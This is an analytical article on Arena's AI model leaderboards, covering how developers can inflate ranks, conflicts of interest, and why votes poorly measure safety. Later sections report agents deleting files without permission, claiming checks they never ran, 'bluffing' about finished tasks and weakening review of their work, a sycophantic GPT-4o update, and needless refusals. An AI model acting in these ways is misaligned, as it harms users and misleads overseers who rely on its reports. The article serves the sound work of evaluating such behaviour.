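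Showdown provides some evidence about continued use, since its users can switch models at any time. When Scale AI published its first ranking, people on its platform used GPT-4.1 far more than other models, although it scored 44 points lower than GPT-5 Chat. Habit may explain this, as GPT-4.1 had been available months longer. The site also nudges users towards the winner after each vote, so even a close match between votes and use would be hard to interpret.

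Arena has collected more direct signs of success since June 2026, when it opened a leaderboard for models that carry out tasks as agents. The scores draw on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the finished files, complain, or ask the model to try again. IT之家's tables for 5 to 11 October list eight models with both a text score and an agent score at the same setting:

| Model | Text score | Agent score |
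|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 | 9.26% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 14.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 | 8.94% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1501 | 12.66% |
| Kimi K3 | 1488 | 3.78% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 1483 | 2.35% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 1480 | 3.52% |
| GLM 5.3 | 1478 | 2.15% |

The rank correlation is 0.86 across all eight models but exactly 0 among the top four. Four models are too few to establish that the true correlation is zero, and the text scores of the three Claude models are too close to separate. Still, the text ranking clearly distinguished the four strongest agents in this group from the four weakest, but it didn't help to choose among the strongest.

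The agent scores are also imperfect. Until 30 September, a model could raise its steerability score on Arena by fixing a mistake after the user pointed it out, but not by getting the task right the first time. Arena's rules for detecting failed commands also counted some correct tests as failures until Arena replaced them in October, which changed many models' ranks on that measure. Downloads and complaints don't show whether the work was sound or saved time. An employer could find out by randomly assigning models of different ranks to similar workers, then comparing how long the work took and how many errors it contained.

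## Can a developer raise its rank without building a better model?

Developers choose which versions of a model to enter on Arena, how many to test first, and which one to release. These choices can raise a model's rank even if every vote is honest. Most of the evidence comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which combined records of about 2 million battles with leaderboard data on 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025.

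*The Leaderboard Illusion* has 13 authors, eight of whom worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. They disclosed this and explained that the study began in late 2024, when they noticed that a Cohere model was appearing in fewer battles than the models of larger companies and asked the organisers why. LMArena answered the paper's claims one by one in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

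### Testing in private

A developer can test an unreleased version of a model, called a private variant, on Arena under a code name. Arena collects votes on the variant, tells the developer its score and then removes it. The developer can test several variants and release the one with the highest score, and the public never sees the others.

To count these variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten to Google, one to the smaller company Reka, and none to academic labs. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included variants on the leaderboard for questions about images.

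The comparison between companies is rough, because models sometimes misreport who made them and the three months included preparations for a major Meta launch. But LMArena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its reply. Singh and colleagues also suspect that the practice began before those three months. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it the next day with a different version of Gemini, which suggests that Google had been testing several versions in parallel.

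Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It said large labs submit more because they build more. It added that Cohere had itself tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, counting image models, which was two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of Cohere's tests were experiments for the paper.

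However, LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in a future version of the policy that every developer may test multiple variants. So the rules allowed private testing, but a small lab might not have realised from them that it could enter ten versions at once.

### How much luck is worth

Picking the highest-scoring variant rewards luck, for the same reason that the top score in a long list tends to be too high. If the variants are equally good, the winner's expected advantage is

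c × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score, roughly half the published margin. The multiplier c is the average value of the highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.54 for ten draws. Gemini 4 Argon's margin of ±9 points in October 2026 corresponds to a standard error of 4.6 points. Multiplying 4.6 by 1.54 gives the excess of about 7 points mentioned earlier for the best of ten equally good models. Fewer votes increase both the standard error and the advantage.

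| Equally good variants tested | Winner's average excess, 4,900 votes each | Winner's average excess, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 7 points | 16 points |
| 27 | 9 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 10 points | 23 points |

LMArena estimated the excess at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives about 13 for 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

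Singh and colleagues' own estimates are much larger and don't agree with each other. They simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200. In their summary of the results, they report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in the detailed account they report about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena correctly objected that the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated scores vary, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Luck alone would add 50 points if each of the 20 variants had only about 145 votes. With thousands of votes each, a gain of that size is possible only if voters really prefer some variants to others.

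In March 2025 Cohere also ran a small test on the live site, entering two identical copies of its model Aya Vision 8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the margin on the difference was about 30. Two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart roughly a quarter of the time, so LMArena had good grounds for calling the gap statistical noise. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the better score, which in this case would have gained it four places.

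Cohere's second pair was two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The margin of error on the difference is about 34 points, so the 38-point gap probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

### Luck fades, but taste does not

New votes reduce the advantage from luck. Suppose the winner of ten private tests enters the leaderboard with 4,900 votes and a score 7 points too high. After another 4,900 votes, the pooled score is 3.5 points too high on average. If Arena instead discards the votes from the private test, the expected excess disappears immediately.

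New votes don't remove an advantage that comes from matching voters' taste. Suppose ten variants are equally accurate and useful but differ in tone, and that this makes their appeal vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. With a standard error of 4.6 points, the highest-scoring variant will score about 24 points above the average. About 2 of those points are luck and will disappear as more people vote. The other 22 will remain, because Arena's voters prefer that variant.

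LMArena defended this kind of selection, arguing that any substantial gain has to come from real improvement in the model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best version. That is true if the best version for Arena's voters is also the best for everyone else. But if voters reward length or a confident tone for its own sake, the developer has found the variant that exploits this most, and a user with different needs gains nothing.

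Singh and colleagues point out that developers usually have to choose among several candidate models at the end of training. The candidates often have different strengths, and a clear lead on Arena can decide the choice. If the candidate that voters liked most is also worse at following long documents, for example, the developer gives up some of that ability for a higher rank, and the ranking doesn't show the loss.

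### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known example is from April 2025, when Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, enough for second place behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score belonged to what Meta called an "experimental chat version", a phrase he had missed at first. Meta had released a different version to the public.

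Testers soon reported that the experimental version of Maverick on LMArena behaved differently from the one available elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers in these battles were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, it fell from second place to fifth. The released version entered the leaderboard soon afterwards and ranked 32nd on 12 April.

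The Decoder cautions that small differences in score separated many of the models, so a gap of 30 places may sound larger than it was. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because the two versions were different models and gave visibly different answers. Style control seems to have captured only part of the difference, since the experimental version still ranked fifth after the adjustment. Either voters liked other things about its manner, or it was better in substance too.

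Meta had not clearly broken a rule. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not explicitly forbid customised entries and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". In the statement Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena nevertheless said that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and announced it was changing its rules.

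Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed the uneven quality of the released models on services that were still setting them up. But in January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, which also reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

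The 27 private variants date from the weeks before this launch. Nobody outside Meta knows how their scores compared or how the company chose the one it advertised. If the variants were equally good, picking the highest scorer would inflate its score by perhaps 10 to 20 points. Tailoring a version to Arena voters could raise the score far more.

### Who gets the votes

A developer that wants to please Arena's voters needs to know what they ask and which answers they choose. A company that runs its own model learns the first of these from the prompts Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their battles, according to Singh and colleagues.

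They estimated each developer's share from the number of battles its models had played:

| Developers | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| All closed models, including those from OpenAI and Google | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

LMArena objected that the paper put open models' share at only 8.8%, while LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. The difference is mostly one of definition, because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

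The shares are unequal partly because LMArena showed some models more often. On their busiest days in early 2025, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for any Reka model. LMArena said it favours the best models, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. Its 2024 paper had proposed choosing pairs to reduce uncertainty in the scores, but Singh and colleagues saw no sign that the site was doing so.

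Extra battles make a model's score more precise but don't raise it on average. They may still help the developer by giving it more data. Testing private variants increases the amount of data a developer gets. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Arena visitors repeat some prompts, so a developer could gain a little by memorising answers to old ones. Among the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies. Learning what kind of answer wins could also help with new prompts.

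### Training on Arena's data

Singh and colleagues tested how much a model could learn from such data by training three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in their training examples. Arena battles supplied none of the examples for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest covered instructions, mathematics, code and several languages.

The three versions then answered the 500 questions of ArenaHard, a benchmark that LMArena's researchers built from difficult Arena prompts. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The versions also took MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

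| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate against Llama on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%. On a 400-point scale, the model went from about 205 points behind Llama to level with it. Most of the improvement came with the first 30%. Singh and colleagues made little effort to optimise the training and think that a company with more data could gain more.

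LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of questions judged by a language model, so the result is not evidence of gains on Arena itself. This objection is partly fair. ArenaHard's rankings have a reported 98.6% correlation with Arena's across ordinary models, but that agreement might not hold for a model trained on similar prompts. No live votes confirm the gain, and the 205 points are not Arena points. The experiment does show that a modest amount of Arena data can make a small model much better at giving answers that a judge prefers on Arena-like prompts.

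It is less clear that the model learned only to please. Singh and colleagues treat the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains don't carry over to other tasks. But MMLU tests factual knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could become much better at planning a trip or explaining an error message without scoring higher on it. A stronger test would have been to give the three versions real requests from people who don't use Arena and have specialists check the answers for mistakes.

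Developers can also benefit without training on the conversations directly. They can use the mix of topics to decide how much code or mathematics to include in training, or have a model write new examples that resemble Arena's. Singh and colleagues think companies probably do this, but have no direct evidence of what any particular company did.

### Removed models

LMArena also decided which models stayed in battles. By April 2025 it had officially retired 47 of the 243 public models, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 had almost stopped appearing, mostly without any announcement. They calculated that this affected 80% of closed models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source models.

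Removing a model can distort the scores because visitors' requests change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model with excellent Russian that was removed in 2023 would have been tested on few Russian prompts, and its score would still reflect the earlier mix. Its old results also affect the scores of the models it was compared with.

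Singh and colleagues simulated four models on two kinds of task to show how removing a model can change a ranking. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. The first 1,000 battles were mostly on the first task and the next 1,000 mostly on the second. When they removed D halfway through, the final order of the models changed. B's early wins over D still counted, but B no longer faced D in the later battles, which were mostly on the task where D was stronger.

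Arena says its reweighting keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often it samples each model, but reweighting can't supply D's missing results on the second task. However, the simulated models had far more uneven abilities than most real ones, so the simulation doesn't show how large the distortion is on the real leaderboard.

A second simulation, with seven models, limited which pairs could be compared, and the lower four came out in the wrong order. This would matter if removals had split Arena's models into groups with hardly any battles between them. Singh and colleagues warn that this could happen but don't show that it has.

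### Entering the same model twice

Besides testing models privately, a developer could get several chances at a good score by releasing several nearly identical models and letting them all compete in public. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this strategy under conditions that favour Arena's method. They assumed that the Bradley–Terry model describes the voters exactly, with no groups of voters who have different tastes.

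Each copy, or clone, of a model gives its developer another chance at first place, because it gets its own random set of votes and the developer benefits from whichever copy does best. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or about 36%. A clone is also a new opponent for every other model, which can help or hurt the original. Hays and colleagues proved that with enough models and enough votes per pair, this effect is too small to cancel the benefit of the extra chance. Their result applies when the model has a real chance of first place on some leaderboard its developer cares about and the developer isn't already sure to win there.

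They then simulated votes, treating the scores on Arena's leaderboards of 1 January 2026 as the models' true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The largest gains were on the coding, expert and multi-turn rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models, and gains on the main text ranking were much smaller. Models with scores close to those of several others gained the most, while the very best and very worst models gained almost nothing.

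A proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, has each developer rank its own models in advance, and no model can score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose two copies of a model with a true score of 1500 get 1507 and 1493 by chance. At present, the developer can cite the 1507. Under the new rule, it keeps the 1507 only if it ranked that copy first. Otherwise, both copies get 1493. The developer can't know which copy will be lucky, so its best score averages 1500, as it would with a single entry.

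In the simulations, developers then gained almost nothing on average from cloning, though a few models still rose by about two places. The overall ranking also became more accurate, because developers supplied true information about the order of their own models. It remained more accurate even when they made a moderate number of mistakes.

A developer might still have reason to misreport the order of its models. Suppose its best model is closed and has no chance of coming first overall, but its second-best could lead the ranking of open-weight models. If the developer orders them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model could lower the open one's rank. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately within each leaderboard, or only where the models' confidence intervals overlap. The basic version also assumes that all the models arrive at once. If a developer could enter copies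 one after another and place each new one at the top of its list, it could keep trying until one got a lucky score.

The method targets luck, so it wouldn't stop a developer from tuning a model to voters' taste. It also wouldn't stop the attack that Fleisig and colleagues simulated, in which the copies help a favoured model by beating its rivals.

### The rules now

Arena has adopted some of the changes its critics asked for. The table compares Singh and colleagues' five main recommendations with Arena's policy as of late October 2026, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

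| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no withdrawals | Developers see the scores privately and may withdraw unreleased variants |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit, subject to the system's capacity |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No quotas |
| Choose pairs so as to reduce uncertainty in the scores | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity" and user experience |
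| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

The rules on released models are stricter. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or hide the result. Developers must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

A company can still have a leaderboard score when it announces a model, but it must confirm in writing that the version Arena tested is identical to the one it will release. It must also publicly promise to make the model available within two weeks. If the versions differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one. Under these rules, Arena would remove an entry like Meta's experimental Maverick, which differed from the version the public received.

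Arena marks a score as preliminary if it is based on votes from anonymous testing, and keeps the label until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, LMArena planned to use such a label only when a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, and to keep it until the model had 2,000 new votes. The current rule covers every anonymously tested model but doesn't specify how many new votes are enough. Hays and colleagues note that developers can't benefit from lucky results in private testing if the public score uses only new votes. Arena could therefore remove that advantage by dropping the test votes.

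Up to 80% of battles can still include an unreleased model, because the rules require only that every battle include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles be between two public models. Arena also shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help improve them. The older rules in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* limited the shared sample to 20% of the votes, but the current policy gives no limit. A developer can therefore still test many versions, study the conversations and release the version that voters like best, and readers of the leaderboard won't know how many it tried.

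### Selling to the companies it ranks

Since September 2025 Arena has also sold evaluations to the developers on its leaderboard, giving them detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round* (Roof and Drew) lists OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. The Next Web (2026) reported in June that the business had annualized revenue of $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay according to how much they use, so they can cut their spending quickly.

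The company's investors expect that revenue to grow. Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm led a $100 million round in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led another round in October 2026, in which Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

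This is a conflict of interest, because Arena depends on money from companies that want to rank high. To address this, Arena promises in *AI Evaluations* to evaluate all models by the same method "with no preferential treatment", to reserve a sizable share of battles for public and open-source models, and to keep key datasets public. It also offers flexible prices to non-profit institutions and developers of open-weight models. Arena has a commercial reason to keep these promises, because a ranking that people believed was for sale would soon be worth little to anyone, including Arena's customers.

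Arena has published the code for its rankings and some of its votes, so outside researchers can confirm that the scores follow from the released data. There is no evidence that a customer has bought a better score. OpenAI is a customer, but none of its models was in the top 15 of the text ranking in November 2026.

But favouritism could take less obvious forms. Arena decides how many variants each company may test when capacity is short, how much conversation data each receives, and which statistical adjustments apply by default. Applying the factuality correction by default, for example, would tend to help OpenAI's models and hurt Google's, and both companies are customers. The published data aren't enough to show whether Arena makes these decisions impartially, partly because they leave out battles with private variants, as Singh and colleagues found. An independent auditor with access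 to the complete records could check. Arena could also state beside each score how many variants the developer tested and whether the developer was a paying customer.

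## Can the votes show that a model is safe?

Even in an arena that no developer could game, a voter may want the harmful answer, like the visitor who wants to open a neighbour's lock, and the person it hurts has no vote. In other cases the answer endangers the voter. Someone with a blocked drain may prefer the shorter of two answers without realising that the products it says to mix give off a poisonous gas. Some harms are also so rare that hardly any voter sees them. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 answers will look harmless in nearly every battle.

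### What a refusal costs

A refusal usually gives the voter nothing useful, so it tends to lose to an answer that fulfils the request. Paid raters rated refusals lower in both PRISM and the study by Hosking and colleagues. Arena's visitors have at least as much reason to dislike refusals, since the requests are their own.

Refusing even a few requests can affect a model's rank near the top of the table. Suppose two models are equally good, except that one refuses 2% of requests and loses all of those battles. It wins half of the other 98%, or 49% overall, which puts it 7 points behind. The same gap separated first and second place in November 2026. A developer could close that gap by training the model never to refuse.

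Voters are often right to vote against a refusal. A chatbot that won't tell a nurse the maximum dose of a painkiller, or won't help a crime novelist describe a burglary, fails its user and protects nobody. But a model that loses a battle because it refused loses the same number of points whether the refusal was needless or prevented a poisoning. To tell the two apart, someone has to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless beforehand and count the refusals in each group. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones that only sound dangerous.

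| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 950 | 300 | 1,250 |
| Discerning | 950 | 20 | 970 |
| Permissive | 200 | 10 | 210 |

The discerning model is as safe as the cautious one and almost as helpful with harmless requests as the permissive one. But if voters always preferred an answer to a refusal and the models were otherwise equal, the permissive model would rank first on these prompts.

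Real Arena prompts contain a much smaller share of harmful requests. In its 2024 paper, LMSYS reported that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. If flagged conversations are excluded from the ranking, visitors can't use them to raise a model's score by rewarding abuse. More of the remaining refusals will also be needless, which makes votes against refusals fairer. But the ranking loses most of its information about the requests where refusing matters most. The tool will still miss some harmful requests that contain no alarming words, such as a polite question about when a neighbour's house is empty.

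### Flattery and false premises

A sycophantic model tells people what pleases them, even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. Suppose a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and asks who was wrong. One answer takes her side, and the other suggests that she apologise. She votes within a minute or two, before she can find out which advice would mend the relationship.

User feedback can encourage flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the model had become so agreeable that it endorsed users' bad ideas. OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, some of the company's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour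 was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from small trials with users.

ChatGPT users rated single answers from a product they knew, whereas Arena's voters compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Seeing a blunt answer beside a flattering one might make the flattery more obvious or more appealing. In both settings, though, the person the model flatters also judges the answer.

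A fixed test can measure some of this behaviour directly. In March 2026 Arena published results from BullshitBench, a set of questions with nonsensical premises. A model passes if it challenges the premise and fails if it accepts the premise and gives a confident, detailed answer. Across more than 80 models, the share of questions on which a model clearly challenged the premise ranged from 2% to 91%. Votes could miss much of this difference. Visitors who invent a nonsense question as a trick will probably vote for the model that objects. Those who sincerely believe the premise are more likely to be hurt by a wrong answer, but they may prefer the model that elaborates on it.

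Other failures appear only after several turns of conversation. *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* describes a May 2026 test in which Telos ran the same scenario ten times on each of 12 leading models. The tester plays a user who starts a harmful roleplay and then, still inside the fiction, begins to show signs of real distress. Only one of the five providers had flagship models that handled the roleplay consistently.

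Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since a model that fails 26% of the time would still pass all ten about 5% of the time. But one bad response is enough to show that the failure can happen. Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most voters would have stopped before the signs of distress appeared. A person absorbed in such a roleplay might also vote for the answer that keeps the story going.

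### Harms too rare to move a score

In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its model GPT-5.6 could accidentally delete users' files. OpenAI's engineering lead, Sottiaux, said such incidents happened "extremely rarely" and that the company was guiding more users towards safer permission settings, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. Losing a thesis this way is a serious harm to the user, even if it rarely happens.

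Rare dangerous answers would hardly change a model's score. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, and voters reject it every time. The model's share of wins against equal opponents falls from 50% to 49.995%, and its score falls by about 0.03 points. If voters prefer the dangerous answer every time, the score rises by the same amount. Either change is far smaller than the margins of error for the leading text models, which ranged from 3 to 9 points in October 2026.

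More votes would not realistically solve the problem. The margin is approximately 680/√n points for n votes, so making it as small as the drop would take about 380 million votes on this one model. By June 2026, Arena had collected 82 million votes across all its models. A new model with 5,000 votes would have only a 39% chance of producing at least one dangerous answer in its battles. At the same rate, a service that gives 10 million answers a day would produce 1,000 dangerous ones daily.

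It is much more efficient to look for the dangerous answers themselves. If a model gives n answers to a random sample of requests and none is dangerous, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers, with 95% confidence, is approximately

3 / n

Finding no dangerous answers in a sample of 30,000 would therefore support the claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Someone competent would still have to check every answer, and the claim would apply only to requests like those in the sample.

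A targeted search can reduce the number of answers that need checking. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* describes a method named LASER, which combines simple statistical classifiers with reasoning models to find the data most worth evaluating for safety. Suppose a classifier picks out 1% of conversations, including all the dangerous ones. The rate of danger in that group is then up to 100 times higher, so about 300 safe answers from it would support the same claim as 30,000 from the whole set. This calculation gives false reassurance if the classifier misses any kind of danger, including kinds nobody has thought of.

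### Damage the user can't see

Harm is especially easy to miss when an agent has access to tools such as a file system and a web browser. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a routine command to build software. The command starts a chain of scripts, one of which leaks and corrupts the user's private key.

Asking for permission first would not protect the user, who can't tell from the command what it will do. Afterwards the user has no record of the damage, and the agent can't identify which files changed either. In one case the paper cites, an agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Nolan (2026) writes in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* that some agents even appear to lie about their work.

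Arena has seen such behaviour among its own users' agents. When people ask for several things at once, the agents usually cover all of them. When they fall short, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, according to Arena (2026), an agent presents the result as complete when it could have disclosed the missing part, which Arena calls "bluffing".

A false claim to have done the work can raise a model's rank on any leaderboard that relies on users' reactions. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a spreadsheet and check the totals, and the agent skips the check but says it did one. If the user doesn't notice, she may mark the task as a success and thank the agent. When Arena launched its main agent ranking, both reactions counted in the model's favour. An agent that admitted skipping the check might have received a complaint.

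### Arena's Alignment Index

Arena's Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, measures such failures. Alignment here means roughly that a model does what its user intends and reports honestly on what it has done. The index compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions in which people gave the models real work. According to UA.News, it counts unauthorised actions, misattributed facts or statements, and false claims about completing tasks. Arena found that alignment had improved from one generation of models to the next, but that even the leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never performed.

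The index belongs to Arena's agent rankings, which don't use votes between answers. According to its published method, Arena picks the model for each session at random. This matters because people bring different tasks to the models they choose. If programmers gave one model their hardest jobs, it would have more chances to fail than a model that people used for birthday invitations.

Even careful counts can mislead if sessions aren't randomly assigned to models. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines how often coding agents oversell their work by making it sound more complete or better checked than it was. It also counts cases where an agent weakens the oversight or review of its work. According to the study, comparisons between models are unreliable because each model in the data had a different, non-random set of sessions.

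The Alignment Index ranks models differently from the votes. Several OpenAI models led its preliminary results, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in sixth place and a Claude Fable model in ninth. In the text ranking that month, Opus 5.5 was second and no OpenAI model was in the top ten. Gemini 4 Argon, the text leader, therefore ranked below those OpenAI models on alignment, if the index included it.

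Alignment also differs from skill as an agent. Arena lists GPT-6.1 Sol among the highest-scoring models on the Alignment Index. But Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which combines users' reactions with signs of technical success, ranked the same model 13th on 22 November, even at maximum effort. It scored 246 points below the leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

These differences mean that a company looking for a trustworthy agent could not rely on the text ranking. They don't prove that voters reward misconduct, because the text ranking comes from chats, where a model has no files to delete, and the same model may run at different settings on different leaderboards.

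The index is also limited by its sample size. Its 90,000 sessions average about 3,300 per model. If two models failed in 4% and 5% of their sessions, the margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point, so the index could only just distinguish them. It is much less informative about rarer failures, because a model with no recorded file deletions in 3,300 sessions could still delete files in about one session in 1,100.

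### Who decides that something went wrong?

Counting failures, unlike counting votes, requires someone to judge whether a failure took place. One person working full time would need more than seven years to read 90,000 sessions at ten minutes each, so researchers working at this scale often use a language model as the judge.

A judge can agree well with people overall and still be poor at finding failures. Prolific runs a leaderboard for alignment in which Claude Opus 4.5 is the main judge. To check it, Prolific had 50 people evaluate a sample of the models' responses. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human ones, but its F1 score for identifying failures was only 0.33. The F1 score combines precision, the share of reported failures that are real, with recall, the share of real failures that the judge reports:

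F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a judge would score 0.33 if half of its reported failures were real and it found a quarter of all the real ones. The two results are compatible because most responses are acceptable. A judge can achieve a high correlation by rating good, average and mediocre responses much as people do, and still miss the few unacceptable ones, which matter most for safety.

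Judges may also favour their own developer's models. Prolific found a bias towards related models of 0.01 points on a scale from 1 to 5, too small to matter. But Arena reported in September 2026 that language models prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. The different formats may explain part of this gap. When two answers are nearly equal, a slight bias can decide a forced choice between them but would hardly change a rating on a five-point scale. Counting failures is more like giving a rating, unless a session is borderline.

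Human labels would avoid a model's bias towards itself, but people can miss hidden damage too. The best evidence for some failures is a record that needs little interpretation, such as a log showing whether the agent ran the test it says it ran.

### Where comparisons can help

What pairwise comparisons measure depends largely on the question and on who answers it. Arena asks its visitors which answer they prefer. A hospital could instead show toxicologists two answers to a question about an overdose and ask which is more likely to get someone hurt. The Bradley–Terry model could combine the toxicologists' choices even if they didn't agree on a numerical scale of danger.

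People affected by a harm can also contribute knowledge that specialists lack. Someone who has lived through a suicidal crisis may notice that one of two replies to a distressed user sounds dismissive, even though both give the same helpline number. Such a difference in tone is hard to describe in a marking scheme but fairly easy to recognise when the replies are side by side.

Comparisons are also useful for finding needless refusals. A developer could collect prompts that experts have already judged harmless, such as questions about killing weeds or symptoms of poisoning in dogs, and have ordinary users compare the models' answers. A refusal that loses on these prompts is nearly always a fault, so the users' votes would match what the safety team wants.

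Language models can do the comparing as well. Chang, Piff and colleagues, in *EigenBench*, have models judge one another on a stated trait, such as kindness. The method then gives more weight to judges that score highly on the trait themselves. If T_ij is the share of its trust that judge i gives to model j, and t_i is the score of model i, the final scores satisfy

t_j = sum over all judges i of (t_i × T_ij)

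Suppose there are only two models, A and B. A gives 60% of its trust to its own answers and 40% to B's, while B gives 70% to A's and 30% to its own. The scores that satisfy the formula are about 0.64 for A and 0.36 for B. The method needs no human raters, so it can cover many more comparisons. But it can't detect a mistake that the models share. If they all rate agreeable answers as kind, a model that flatters users will get the highest score, and its judgements will then carry the most weight.

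Comparisons only rank answers against each other, even when the judges are excellent. The least dangerous of ten answers about mixing chemicals may still put someone in hospital, and adding a much worse answer would not make the others safer. Arena's "both are bad" button lets voters give something closer to an absolute judgement, but the scores treat that vote as an ordinary tie.

One solution is to include a reference answer that specialists have agreed is barely acceptable. The share of a model's answers that they judge worse than the reference is then a failure rate that doesn't depend on which other models are in the test. Another solution is to keep preference rankings separate from safety tests. Prolific's *Leaderboards* page lists HUMAINE, its ranking of human preferences, separately from its alignment leaderboard, which tests how models behave under realistic pressure.

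### Defined harms, absolute rates and adversaries

A claim that a model is safe has to specify the harm. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) sorts 37 behaviours into six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting correction and control by people) and scheming (pursuing hidden aims). It tests 24 models on 904 scenarios. A language model judges the results, and human raters serve as a check.

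The results partly support using a single alignment score. In a statistical analysis, one general factor explained a substantial part of the differences between models across behaviours, much as general intelligence does for scores on different mental tests. A model that does well on honesty therefore tends to do well on other behaviours. This is only a tendency, so a user who needs protection from one particular harm still needs the result for that harm.

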